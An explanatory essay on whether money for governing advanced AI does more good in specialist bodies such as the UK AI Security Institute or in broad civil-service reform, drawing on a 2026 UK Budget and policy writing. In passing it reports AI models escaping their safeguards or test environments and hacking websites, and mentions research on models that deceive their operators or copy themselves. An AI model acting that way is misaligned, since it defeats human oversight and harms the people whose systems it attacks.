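# Specialist AI bodies or broad administrative reform: where money for governing AI does more good

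## The two ways to spend the money

Governance funding is public or philanthropic money that helps governments become better able to handle advanced AI. Advanced AI here means general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The money has two main uses. It can pay for a specialist body, a government unit whose job is to understand, test, advise on or regulate one technology. It can also pay for broad administrative reform, which means changes to hiring, procurement, procedure, data and management across government.

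Supporters of specialist bodies doubt that officials can govern a technology that nobody in government understands, while supporters of reform doubt that expertise does much good in a state that hires slowly and struggles to buy working software. Most governments do some of both, so a treasury or foundation has to decide where the next million would do more good. Budgets seldom make this choice explicit, but the British budget of autumn 2026 came close.

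### The British Budget of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), presented his first Budget, which included more than £700m for AI. The Budget followed two security incidents involving AI, both reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had slipped its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used on the web. The PHP flaws took 32 British government services offline for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

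Most of the lines in the package come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a press release of 24 October. Koopman reported two more in *Budget 2026* (2026) on the day of the speech, and the trade association techUK listed another afterwards in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

| Line | Sum | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Tests of new AI systems, research, technical standards | HM Treasury |
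| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures | HM Treasury |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Monitoring of AI agents that act outside their intended controls, and response to incidents | Koopman |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weak points in critical infrastructure | HM Treasury |
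| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI-driven cyber defence, with a £25m challenge fund for firms | HM Treasury |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools and local authorities | Koopman |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | £60m | AI work across government | techUK |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Adoption of AI by councils and businesses in three Yorkshire regions | HM Treasury; techUK |
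| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years of research on AI, jobs and productivity | HM Treasury |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investment in British AI companies | HM Treasury |
| R&D Procurement Scheme | £60m or £80m | Contracts for new products in health, care and AI security | HM Treasury; techUK |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Training in chip design | HM Treasury |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | Rewards for useful AI, starting with health | HM Treasury |

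The Treasury also promised a centre in Manchester to train government cyber and AI experts, but gave no separate figure for it. The two figures for the procurement scheme differ because the Treasury published its number four days before the Budget and techUK counted afterwards. The higher figure, £80m, is probably right because Professional Security (2026), reporting on the Budget, gave £140m for the Sovereign AI Unit, which equals the £60m investment fund plus £80m for the scheme. With that figure, the table totals £765m.

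How much of this money goes to specialist units depends on how strictly one counts. The AI Security Institute, the agentic unit and the AI Economics Institute clearly specialise in AI, and together they get £183m, a little under a quarter of the total. The biosecurity laboratory and the vulnerability centre are also dedicated technical units, but they use AI as a tool for work on biology and computer security. Including them raises the figure to £353m, or 46%.

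The general running of government got much less. The Pathfinder Fund and the money for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils come to £84m, about 11%, or 15% on a generous count that includes the local partnerships, which are partly about better council services. Even this money is for AI and cyber projects inside ordinary institutions. None of the money in the table is for changing how the civil service recruits, promotes or buys, though Entrepreneur UK's *Budget puts tech ambition to the test* noted that the Budget did set out plans to use AI to raise productivity across the civil service.

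Outside the AI package, ordinary departments were losing money. Healey asked each to cut its capital budget by 1% between 2027-28 and 2029-30, which would raise about £3bn for defence, according to LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts*. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, estimated that under current plans most departments faced real-terms cuts of 2.6% a year in the last three years of its forecast. Hindustan Times' *Britain’s defensive budget did little to tackle deeper problems*, which reported that estimate, described the government as unlikely to get such cuts past its own MPs.

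One Budget is not enough to judge the national balance, though. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departmental budgets for several years, the science and technology department received £1.2bn for digital priorities shared across departments. The AI Security Institute received £240m, a fifth as much, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Money for general administration tends to come in settlements like this, under headings that do not mention AI, so counting only the lines with "AI" in the title will miss most of it.

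### What each use pays for

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the clearest British example of a specialist body. It examines the most powerful models before release, and the AI minister, Narayan (2026), put its technical staff at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal centre that tests AI models and was originally the US AI Safety Institute.

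A specialist AI body spends its budget mainly on salaries, computing power and access to models. Salaries are usually the largest need, because the people who can test a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) can also work for the companies that build them. The body needs computing power because its tests involve running the models many times. Money alone does not secure access, because the companies own the models and decide what to share unless a law compels them. Companies can also donate access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in model credits, which are prepaid use of their systems. The full amount would be twice what the Treasury is putting in, though the companies set the value of the credits.

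Administrative reform is less visible than a specialist body because it produces no new building or logo. In one current case, North Carolina's legislature judged the state's civil service system unfit for purpose and asked the state's director of human resources to propose a complete replacement. In the 1950s, under the Eisenhower administration's "work simplification", US federal agencies routinely reviewed and streamlined their own procedures. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, describes both cases in *State Capacity for the AI Era*, a ChinaTalk interview about her case for reform.

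A grant or budget line for reform might pay for a team that rewrites hiring rules, new contracts and the staff to manage them, data systems that let two departments see the same record, or training. Some of the most valuable changes cost little. Repealing a rule takes a few officials, a lawyer, and a minister or legislature willing to spend time on it, and that willingness is usually the hardest part to secure. A large grant can therefore hire thirty engineers for a specialist body much more reliably than it can get a legislature to act.

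Some spending falls between the two. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, reports that two pilots using frontier AI helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. The work took specialist skill, but it made systems safer across departments. A sensible way to classify such spending is by who keeps the ability afterwards. The money has bought a specialist service if a department must call the technical team back each time, and general competence if the department can find and repair its own weaknesses after the team leaves. General competence means the ability of ordinary departments to decide, hire, buy, coordinate and deliver, whatever the task.

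Either kind of spending can be limited by absorptive capacity, a term the literature uses in two senses. For money, it means how much funding a body can spend before more adds little. For knowledge, it means an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use outside expertise.

The new £120m for the AI Security Institute equals two years of the £60m annual budget that DSIT, then the science and technology department, had planned for it, which raises the question of how fast the institute can find people worth hiring. What those people learn about a model will be useful only if officials elsewhere can understand it and know what to do about it.

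### Who pays, and for what

Treasuries provide almost all the money for both specialist AI bodies and broad administrative reform. Only they can put an official on the permanent staff, and only a government unit can hold legal authority, meaning the power to demand information, impose conditions or stop something. That authority is granted by legislatures and cannot be granted by private donors.

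Foundations have much less money than governments but more freedom in how they spend it. They can fund an idea years before a minister takes an interest and keep funding it after an election. Broadly, they can pay for research, fellowships, advocacy, and outside experts whom officials may consult. The law restricts each of these, and the American rules matter most because so much of the philanthropic money for AI policy is American.

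US tax law penalises a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying. The foundation may pay for research and for nonpartisan analysis that legislators later use. It may also give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, but the charity must keep lobbying to a limited share of its work. Neither may support a candidate for office. In Britain a charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change serves its charitable purposes, but it may not back a party.

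Separate American rules govern gifts to the government itself. A federal agency can generally accept outside money only where Congress has authorised it to, and a criminal statute forbids private parties to pay or top up an official's salary for official work. A foundation therefore cannot double the pay of a government AI tester, but it can pay for people from outside to work in government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and certain non-profit organisations for up to two years at a time, and the lending institution may go on paying them. Congressional offices take fellows on similar terms.

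The Recoding America Fund works this way on the reform side. Pahlka founded it after readers of her 2023 book *Recoding America* kept telling her that she had described the failures of American government well, but that her remedies were "ideas without a constituency". Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that designs funds for donors, suggested that she raise money to build one. The Fund has a six-year timeline. Its chief executive, Anne Healy, is a former economist at the US Agency for International Development, and its leadership includes former staff of both Democrats and Republicans, according to FedScoop's *In the Age of DOGE, New Venture Aims War Chest*.

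It has four aims. Government should be able to hire, manage and keep the right people. Those people should spend their time on the right work, which means clearing away accumulated procedure. They should have systems that suit the job. And they should test policies and adjust them as they go, rather than fix every step in advance as is usual now. In North Carolina, the Fund has supplied fellows to help the state think through its new civil service system, but the state still has to adopt and run the result.

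The best-known funder on the specialist side is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports several causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and its stated purpose in AI is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced systems. Its AI grants fund technical safety research, policy research, and training and placing people. One grantee, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, places fellows with technical knowledge in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

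So the two funders pay for much the same thing, a capable person on loan to a government, and differ over where to send that person. The choice is a little different for a foundation than for a treasury. The Treasury can create a National Agentic Security Unit itself. A foundation that thinks such a unit worthwhile can only pay for the research that makes the case and train some of the people who might one day staff it, and it still depends on a government to create the unit.

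Both kinds of payer have to answer the same questions before they can say which use does more good:

- Does general competence carry over to a technical crisis of a kind that government has not met before?
- Did earlier agencies for new technologies keep their expertise and their independence, and for how long?
- Do governments perform better after moving tasks into separate agencies, or after reforming the whole?
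- Have the AI institutes found things that mattered, and did anyone with the power to decide act on them?
- How much more money, and how much more outside knowledge, can each use take in?
- Is a specialist body worth more inside a competent government, or worth most where the rest of government is weak?

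## The case for specialist bodies

People who would put the next million into a specialist body seldom claim that the rest of government does not matter. They claim that a small expert unit is what money can buy in time. Their case runs in four steps:

1. Judging a frontier model takes expert staff, computing power, security clearances and working relations with the developers. Nobody can put these together in the middle of a crisis.
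2. A government can exempt a small unit from its pay and hiring rules much sooner than it can change those rules for the whole civil service.
3. A modest sum is large beside such a unit's budget, so whoever gave the money can see what it did.
4. Nobody can reliably name the reform that would improve all of a government's decisions.

This argument combines steps from a legal essay, a think-tank commentary, an account by a man who helped set up the British institute, and an essayist's reply to a reader. No single writer makes the whole argument, and some steps are much stronger than others.

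### Why the work has to start early

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the point about time. Winter and Bullock, who work at a research organisation called the Institute for Law & AI, argue for the strategy in the title, under which governments should hold back from heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

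Their argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows much about what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that its military uses make some government oversight inevitable. The fourth is that the institutions for that oversight will take years to build, so a government cannot wait until the technology exists. In an undated preview, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published essay omits it, so pessimists can accept the argument too.

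They say it is slow to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write legal powers that can adapt. They also expect governments to start late, because people underestimate exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

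The history of the US AI Safety Institute gives a rough idea of how long such work takes. The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to show it major new models before and after release, and on 19 November 2024 the institute published its first pre-deployment evaluation, of an Anthropic model. Brookings' commentary *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), the source of these dates, urged Congress to make the institute permanent and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts.

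The institute took a little over a year to publish its first result, and it had very little money. Rob Reich, a political scientist on loan to the institute from Stanford, recalled in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, that Congress never authorised or funded it. Its money came from what he called "couch change" in the Commerce Department's budget. A better-funded team might have been quicker, so "years" is probably too long an estimate for a first competent test, though even one year is far too long once a dangerous model exists.

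In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, and the UK AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported that the institute published its evaluation within a week. It could do so because it had been hiring testers and building relations with AI companies since 2023.

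Some of what a tester needs is available only to governments. Judging whether a model's answers would help somebody build a weapon may require information that states keep secret, and CEPA notes that the national institutes can see security information that the AI companies cannot. Brookings adds that only a government agency can bring together all the relevant companies and researchers. Winter and Bullock point out that even the best-known proposals for private regulators depend on a capable government office to license and supervise them.

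### Exceptions for a few people

Winter and Bullock call recruiting and keeping first-rate people the most important part of the effort. They want governments to hire more expertise than present rules require, as a reserve. The obstacles are low pay and slow hiring, which advocates of broad reform would fix for all government staff. Supporters of specialist bodies answer that a minister can exempt a hundred people from the usual pay and hiring rules this year.

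Suppose a government must pay £50,000 a year above its normal scale to attract a good model tester. That would cost £5m a year for a hundred testers, but £25bn for the roughly half a million people in the British civil service. A finance ministry that resists a general pay rise may therefore agree to an exception for specialists.

The UK institute shows how much a pay exception can achieve. Staff below its senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is high for a government job but very low for the field. Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some described their work as a "tour of duty". The exception brought pay close enough to the market for a sense of public service to make up the difference.

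Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that its success came from "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". He was assessing his own project, and he did not compare it with units that had the same advantages and failed. But if he is right, a state that generally struggles to hire technical people can still hire them for a single body, provided that ministers are committed enough.

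Money is only one of Bradley's four causes. Political will and freedom from civil service rules have to come from ministers, who provided both to the British institute in 2023, when the government was hosting the first major AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers in other countries, or in later years, may not have a similar occasion to act.

### What a modest sum can do

A small sum can matter to a specialist body because its budget is small. Winter and Bullock put the UK institute's funding at roughly ten times that of CAISI, the American centre. The UK institute's planned funding is £60m a year, so CAISI's may be about £6m. On that estimate, a foundation that lent CAISI ten experts at £150,000 each would add a quarter to its resources. The same £1.5m, spread over the roughly two million civilians who work for the US federal government, comes to less than £1 each.

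That comparison unfairly favors the specialist body, because nobody would spread reform money evenly per person. A team of five that gets one bad hiring rule repealed can affect every department, and its chance of success matters far more than its share of the budget. The sounder part of the argument is that a specialist body's work is easier to measure. A funder can count a testing body's staff, the models it has examined (more than 30 in the British case, by CEPA's count) and the flaws that developers fixed afterwards. It is much harder to show that a change in management training improved a decision three years later.

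A funder who wants something to show for the money may favour specialist bodies simply because their work is easy to measure. But easily measured work is not necessarily more valuable, and the number of models tested is weak evidence of whether anyone became safer.

### Which reform would help?

The doubt about identifying the right reform comes from an exchange between Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and a reader of his essay *Racing through a minefield*. The essay, published in December 2022, is about what companies and governments should do when somebody is close to building a dangerous AI system. The reader asked whether it would help to improve society's institutions first, and suggested prediction markets (in which people bet on future events), charter cities and better voting systems, but conceded that such ideas might take decades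 to reach national government.

The reply is almost certainly Karnofsky's own, since it answers a question to the essay's author and explains that author's choice of work. He agreed that better institutions could help and was glad that others worked on them, but he had two reasons for working on something else. He thought the mismatch in timing was a big problem. He also found it very hard to identify specific changes that would improve all decision-making, because the long-run effects of any reform, such as a new voting system, are hard to predict as circumstances change.

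Karnofsky preferred to identify the specific measures that would do most to reduce the largest risks, and only then ask which institutional changes would help people judge and carry out those measures. He followed this plan in his later work, advertising for paid case studies on standards in May 2023 and publishing a set of them from various industries in June 2024.

The argument about timing has grown stronger since Karnofsky wrote, when no government had an AI safety institute. Less than four years later, the British institute warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure, by which time a decade-long reform begun when he wrote would still have been unfinished.

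His doubt about identifying good reforms is a weaker argument against administrative reform, because the reader had asked about large and mostly untried ideas. The effects of a law that halves the time it takes to hire an engineer are more immediate and easier to foresee than those of a new voting system. A reform can also be worth its cost without improving every decision, as long as it improves enough of them.

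Working backwards from a future need remains good advice, but it does not always lead to a specialist body. Suppose a government may one day have to stop the release of a dangerous model. It would need people who can test the model, a law that allows it to step in, and lawyers and officials who can, over a weekend, draft an order that will survive in court. Those lawyers and officials work in ordinary departments.

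### What *Radical Optionality* does not settle

Supporters of specialist bodies can cite Winter and Bullock on the need to start early, but not on where to spend, because they argue for government capacity in general and never rank specialist units above reform. They ask Congress to give CAISI a firm legal basis, a wider mandate and more money. They also ask for new hiring and contracting powers, a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency, and faster recruitment in the EU. They describe more money for the AI offices as necessary but not sufficient. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version that July, praised the British institute's early successes and in the same passage called for reform of government hiring and contracting.

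Their reasoning about cost cannot be used to rank the options either. They think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, as long as it does not hold back innovation. When the stakes are as high as those of the Industrial Revolution, they argue, a measure is justified even if it has a 95% chance of being a waste. That reasoning would justify both a testing laboratory and an overhaul of the civil service. Someone with a fixed sum needs to know which has the better chance of success per pound, so the case for specialist bodies has to rest on the other three steps.

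### Advice without authority

Critics object that a body of experts with no power can only observe companies. The UK institute cannot force a company to do anything. It also does not learn how the leading models are trained, The Star reported, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so it cannot always shame a company in public.

The AI Security Institute says its tests give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. It also says that the tests are not safety certificates, that it never endorses a model as safe, and that it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. In *Reflections on AISI*, a former research director described research that feeds unusually directly into policy and plenty of access to senior decision makers. He was encouraging readers to apply for jobs there, so he had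 a reason to describe it favourably.

Brookings offers a different reply, that a testing body can get its influence from the market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the US institute, has tested facial recognition software since 2017. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, NIST ranks them by accuracy, and buyers use the rankings to choose. A tester of frontier models could reward careful companies in the same way.

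Voluntary testing works for companies that want a good mark, but it does less about developers that do not. Brookings' example of a careless developer is DeepSeek, a Chinese company with little reason to volunteer for an American test. Outsiders could examine DeepSeek's R1 model anyway, because the company had published it for download. A government could not examine a model this way if a reluctant developer kept it on its own servers.

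Winter and Bullock would add limited powers now and leave stronger ones for later. They want a law requiring developers to report to the government on their most advanced models. They estimate that an abandoned American proposal of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They know this alarms people who fear that regulators will look for reasons to use new powers, but they answer that a better-informed government will need a less heavy-handed response in an emergency. They also argue that the ability to test models, unlike sweeping emergency powers, does little to help a government abuse its citizens.

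This answers the fear of overreach well but only partly answers the charge of powerlessness, because paying for more testers does not give anyone the authority to act on what they find.

### Dependence on the companies

The U.K.'s AI safety institute depends on industry for almost everything it does, although a state institute is supposed to be independent. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described its researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

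The institute gets the models it needs through agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best candidates for its jobs come from the same companies and may go back to them. Bradley is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. The state can manage these conflicts of interest, but at a financial cost to the people involved. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The Star put Anthropic's value at about $4bn at the beginning of 2023 and reported that it could soon reach $900bn.

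The model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory also tie it to those companies. The credits save the laboratory money now, but if its scientists build their detection tools around these models, the Treasury will have to pay for the models once the credits run out, or pay to rebuild the tools. If the credits reach the full £200m over four years, replacing them at the same rate would cost £50m a year, close to the AI Security Institute's whole planned budget.

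The same government that buys from AI companies also tests their models for danger and may one day want to delay a release. Even an honest official may hesitate to upset such a large supplier.

Defenders can point out that a separate body, not the laboratory, judges the models the laboratory uses, and that its credits come from two rivals, so neither has sole influence over it. They can also say that the companies need the institutes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing by third parties "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", and a company that wants governments and banks to trust its products gains from a state examiner with access to secret information. Broad reform would face the same problem, since a council or hospital that modernises with AI will often buy from the same few firms.

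Government testers and AI companies do need each other, but nobody has tested that relationship hard. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release when the British institute said how dangerous it was, so the finding did not require the company to give up anything more. A finding that stood in the way of a launch the company wanted would be a better test. Until then, a government can depend less on the companies by paying for its testers' computing itself and by putting access to models into law. More testers will not help if the companies can refuse them access.

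### Preparing for the wrong threat

A specialist body has to choose what to focus on, and it may choose badly. CEPA notes that the UK institute does not cover every danger, and that other organisations have emerged to address particular ones. METR, in Berkeley, tests whether models could copy themselves and operate on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive the people who run them.

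Predictions about AI go out of date quickly. In March 2025 Brookings urged the US institute to focus on biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and hacking, and dismissed fears of out-of-control AI as science fantasy that distracted policymakers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hacking was on Brookings's list, and the incident was nothing like the extinction it had in mind. But an AI system escaping its controls was the kind of danger it had told the institute to leave aside.

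Winter and Bullock reply that skilled people adapt better than fixed rules. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that covered only models costing more than $100m to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months DeepSeek had produced a model that rivalled the best after a final training run that apparently cost less than $6m, so the bill's threshold would have been out of date almost at once. Changing it would have taken a new law, and a testing team can write a new test much faster than a legislature can pass a bill. The US institute's first evaluation covered a model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards.

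The reply holds as long as testing a model can reveal the next threat. A team that has examined models for hacking skills can learn to examine them for deception. It can help much less with a sudden loss of jobs, a failure in a payment system that nobody knew relied on AI, or a dispute over who may order a data centre to shut down. In those cases the first to act will be officials in labour ministries, central banks and energy regulators, most of whom have never tested a model.

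## The case for broad administrative reform

Advocates of broad administrative reform argue that, whatever form an AI crisis takes, ordinary officials will have to hire people, sign contracts, draft orders and get help to the public. Since nobody can describe the crisis in advance, advocates would rather strengthen the abilities that every response requires. They add that AI will change the work of every department, including those with no AI unit, and that better hiring and purchasing would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

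Jennifer Pahlka supplies the best examples for this argument but makes only part of it. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, Pahlka (2024) spoke to a US Senate committee about the government's own use of AI, and said that AI safety experts were better placed than she was to discuss limits on the technology. The steps in the argument about crises come from other writers, some of whom also want specialist bodies.

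### Buying and hiring

Her first example concerns Jez Humble, a software expert who joined 18F, a team of technologists inside the US federal government. Humble wanted to buy cloud computing, which means renting computers over the internet and paying for the amount used. When a website gets more visitors, the provider adds capacity and the bill goes up.

Humble took a great deal of data to his meeting with the contracting officer, the official with the power to sign the purchase. The officer needed to know how much cloud computing the government would use. Humble explained that nobody could know, and that the point of the service was that buyers didn't have to. He compared it to petrol for a car. After more than two hours, the officer explained how government contracts work: "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags." Humble eventually got the cloud services, but on worse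 terms than a private company would have had and after far more time and expense.

The same difficulty arises with AI. Developers usually charge for access to their models by the amount used, and a team testing a new model cannot know how many runs it will need to find something. The story also shows that a specialist post offers little protection from such problems. 18F was a specialist body, yet Humble spent most of his time there on administrative battles.

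But this example involves a slow purchase in normal times, so it is little evidence of what would happen in a crisis. US procurement rules let agencies skip full competition when a need is urgent. They also allow contracts for an indefinite quantity within stated limits, so the officer's training and caution may have been as much of an obstacle as the law. A government could also let its AI testers avoid that conversation by giving them their own contracting powers, as supporters of specialist bodies propose.

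Hiring can go wrong in a similar way. *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes the case of Jack Cable, who beat 600 other researchers in a 2017 contest to find security flaws in the Pentagon's software. The Pentagon's digital team, which ran the contest, encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer could not match the programming tools on his CV to the wording of the job description and rejected him in the first round. When the team intervened, the personnel office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy, an electronics chain, for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in.

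Half of federal hiring attempts fail, according to Pahlka's testimony, and technologists willing to serve can easily wait nine months. A pay and hiring exception for an AI institute would help it recruit someone like Cable, but it would not help a hospital system or tax office that needed such a person the week after a major hack.

### A surge in unemployment claims

Pahlka's second example is closer to something AI might cause. If many people lost their jobs to AI within a few months, they would turn first to unemployment insurance, which American states run under federal law. She told ChinaTalk that New Jersey's programme has 7,119 pages of active regulations and has to handle ten or twenty times its usual number of claims in a crisis.

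Long rules matter most when claims surge. At two minutes a page, a new claims officer would need almost six weeks of full-time work to read New Jersey's rules once. A state therefore cannot handle a surge simply by hiring temporary staff, and claims wait for the few people who already know the system. In the summer of 2020 Pahlka worked on the backlog in California, where the rules ran to nearly 10,000 pages. One claims processor there still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. None of the department's 5,000 staff understood how all its computer systems worked together, and the department had spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement.

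New Jersey received more than 900,000 unemployment claims between the start of the pandemic and 30 April 2020, the news site Insider NJ reported. A claims system that could handle such a surge would also help people who lose their jobs to software. Testing AI models would not help them pay their rent.

The example is weaker evidence that long rules cause the failure. In a panel discussion published by Statecraft, Pahlka said that states had fixed almost none of the problems the pandemic exposed, but she made an exception for New Jersey, the state with the 7,119 pages, which she said had "done a great job". According to a press release from the State of New Jersey (2024), the state launched a rebuilt online application in May 2024, after the federal labour department had picked it as one of two states for a pilot. This targeted project went ahead with the rules still in place.

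New Jersey could not have cut all the rules by itself. In *Prepared Remarks to the Senate Labor Committee*, its labour commissioner, Asaro-Angelo, said that unemployment insurance was a federal programme and that this limited the changes a state could make, even ones that would help workers. Job losses from AI might also last longer than those of 2020. A good claims system would pay people on time, but legislators would still have to decide how long to pay them and who would fund the payments.

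### A crisis that nobody can describe in advance

The argument from uncertainty also has a supporter at Coefficient Giving, the best-known funder on the specialist side. Caleb Watney, its new head of public policy, is building a team to strengthen the institutions that will deal with powerful AI. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (July 2026), he argued that experts change their minds too often for a master plan to be worth looking for. Two or three years earlier, he writes, AI safety researchers mostly agreed that developers should include safety research in the text from which models learn, so that models would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because the same text can teach a model how to evade safeguards.

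He concludes that money should go to "wise, capable institutions" that can take in new information, act on it and undo their mistakes. He also thinks good results come together. A government that can respond quickly when AI exposes a weakness in its computer systems can probably also speed up clinical trials for AI-designed drugs, since both depend on the same kinds of people, powers and flexible funding.

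Suppose a government faces ten equally likely kinds of AI crisis. A testing unit would cut the damage by 40% in three of them and do nothing in the other seven. Better hiring and contracting would cut it by 12% in all ten. Both options reduce the damage by 12% on average, but reform is the safer choice because the testing unit has a 70% chance of achieving nothing.

The 12% is the doubtful figure because it assumes that competence built for ordinary tasks helps a good deal in a new kind of crisis. The ten crises are also unlikely to be equally bad, and a testing unit may be most useful in the worst of them.

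Watney wants to build general competence by giving Congress more staff and expertise. He also wants about $84m a year for CAISI, roughly what Britain plans to spend on its institute; a body to investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes; and a reserve of technical experts with security clearances. Most of what he proposes to build is specialised, so he offers better support for keeping options open than for putting general reform first.

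### Competent people or worried people

Uncertainty also affects which people a funder should try to place in government. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, thought that people worried about AI risk had been seeking influence in ways that provoked a backlash, such as raising a lot of money and favouring those who shared their worries for jobs and grants. One remedy he suggested was to care less about whether decision-makers are worried now and more about whether they are broadly competent and respond sensibly under stress. He expected competent people to start taking AI seriously as it becomes more powerful, without being told to.

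Lukas Gloor replied the same day that this was a good point, but that anyone who still dismisses the risk probably lacks an important kind of competence. He thought this inference was stronger for machine-learning scientists than for policy staff in Washington, who have had less contact with the technology. Ngo agreed in part, but said that people who take the risk seriously tend to lack a different kind of competence, because being good at taking abstract ideas seriously usually trades off against being good at working in complex, fast-moving situations.

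If Ngo is right, a foundation that pays for fellows in government should give more weight to a record of getting things done in a crisis. But a specialist body could follow this advice about choosing people as easily as a tax office could. Ngo's forecast is also open to doubt. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argued that AI safety will divide Americans by party as it becomes more prominent. In that case, competent officials might split along party lines even with the same evidence.

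### AI in every department

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest argument about ordinary departments. Vaintrob feared that the US government was falling behind the companies it has to oversee. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving very little for civilian agencies.

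She argues that a regulator without good AI tools may be unable to see what companies are doing with theirs. She also argues that when an agency puts off using AI, pressure to automate builds until a public failure or a new administration forces the agency to act in a hurry. By then it has few staff who understand the systems, fewer suppliers to choose from and no time for testing, and the systems have become more capable and therefore more dangerous to deploy badly. Gradual adoption would let the agency make its mistakes while they were still small.

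She attributes slow adoption to problems any reformer would list. Agencies have too few technical staff, tangled purchasing rules and old computer systems, and employees who try something new take a risk and gain little if it works. Most of her remedies are therefore general, such as faster procurement and common data standards. But she also wants standby teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow in an emergency, and enough money for NIST to test models. She accepts that wider use of AI would make the government more dependent on its suppliers.

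Departments also matter because they have to carry out whatever an AI unit recommends. Pahlka describes a "cascade of rigidity", in which a law starts out flexible and each level of the hierarchy makes it a little stricter to be safe. The Federal Information Security Management Act, for example, offers about 300 security controls, and teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their system. She writes that they routinely have to apply all of them, because nobody further up has the expertise to judge the choice and a compliance officer would be blamed for any gap. That can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, so the system ends up less secure.

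She expected the same to happen to federal guidance on AI, and one case had already occurred. A policymaker told health researchers that some programmes sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation. Somebody eventually corrected the mistake. An AI institute could write excellent advice on defending government networks, and departments could still turn it into a 300-item checklist. Her evidence is a handful of cases chosen by a campaigner for reform, so it shows how good advice can go wrong but not how often.

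### If AI disappoints

Better administration is useful whatever happens to AI, whereas a specialist AI body loses much of its purpose if progress stalls, although its computer security skills would still be useful. Pahlka testified that one in six eligibility decisions for SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, was wrong in substance, and that the rate reached 44% with procedural errors included. Correcting those decisions would help poor families.

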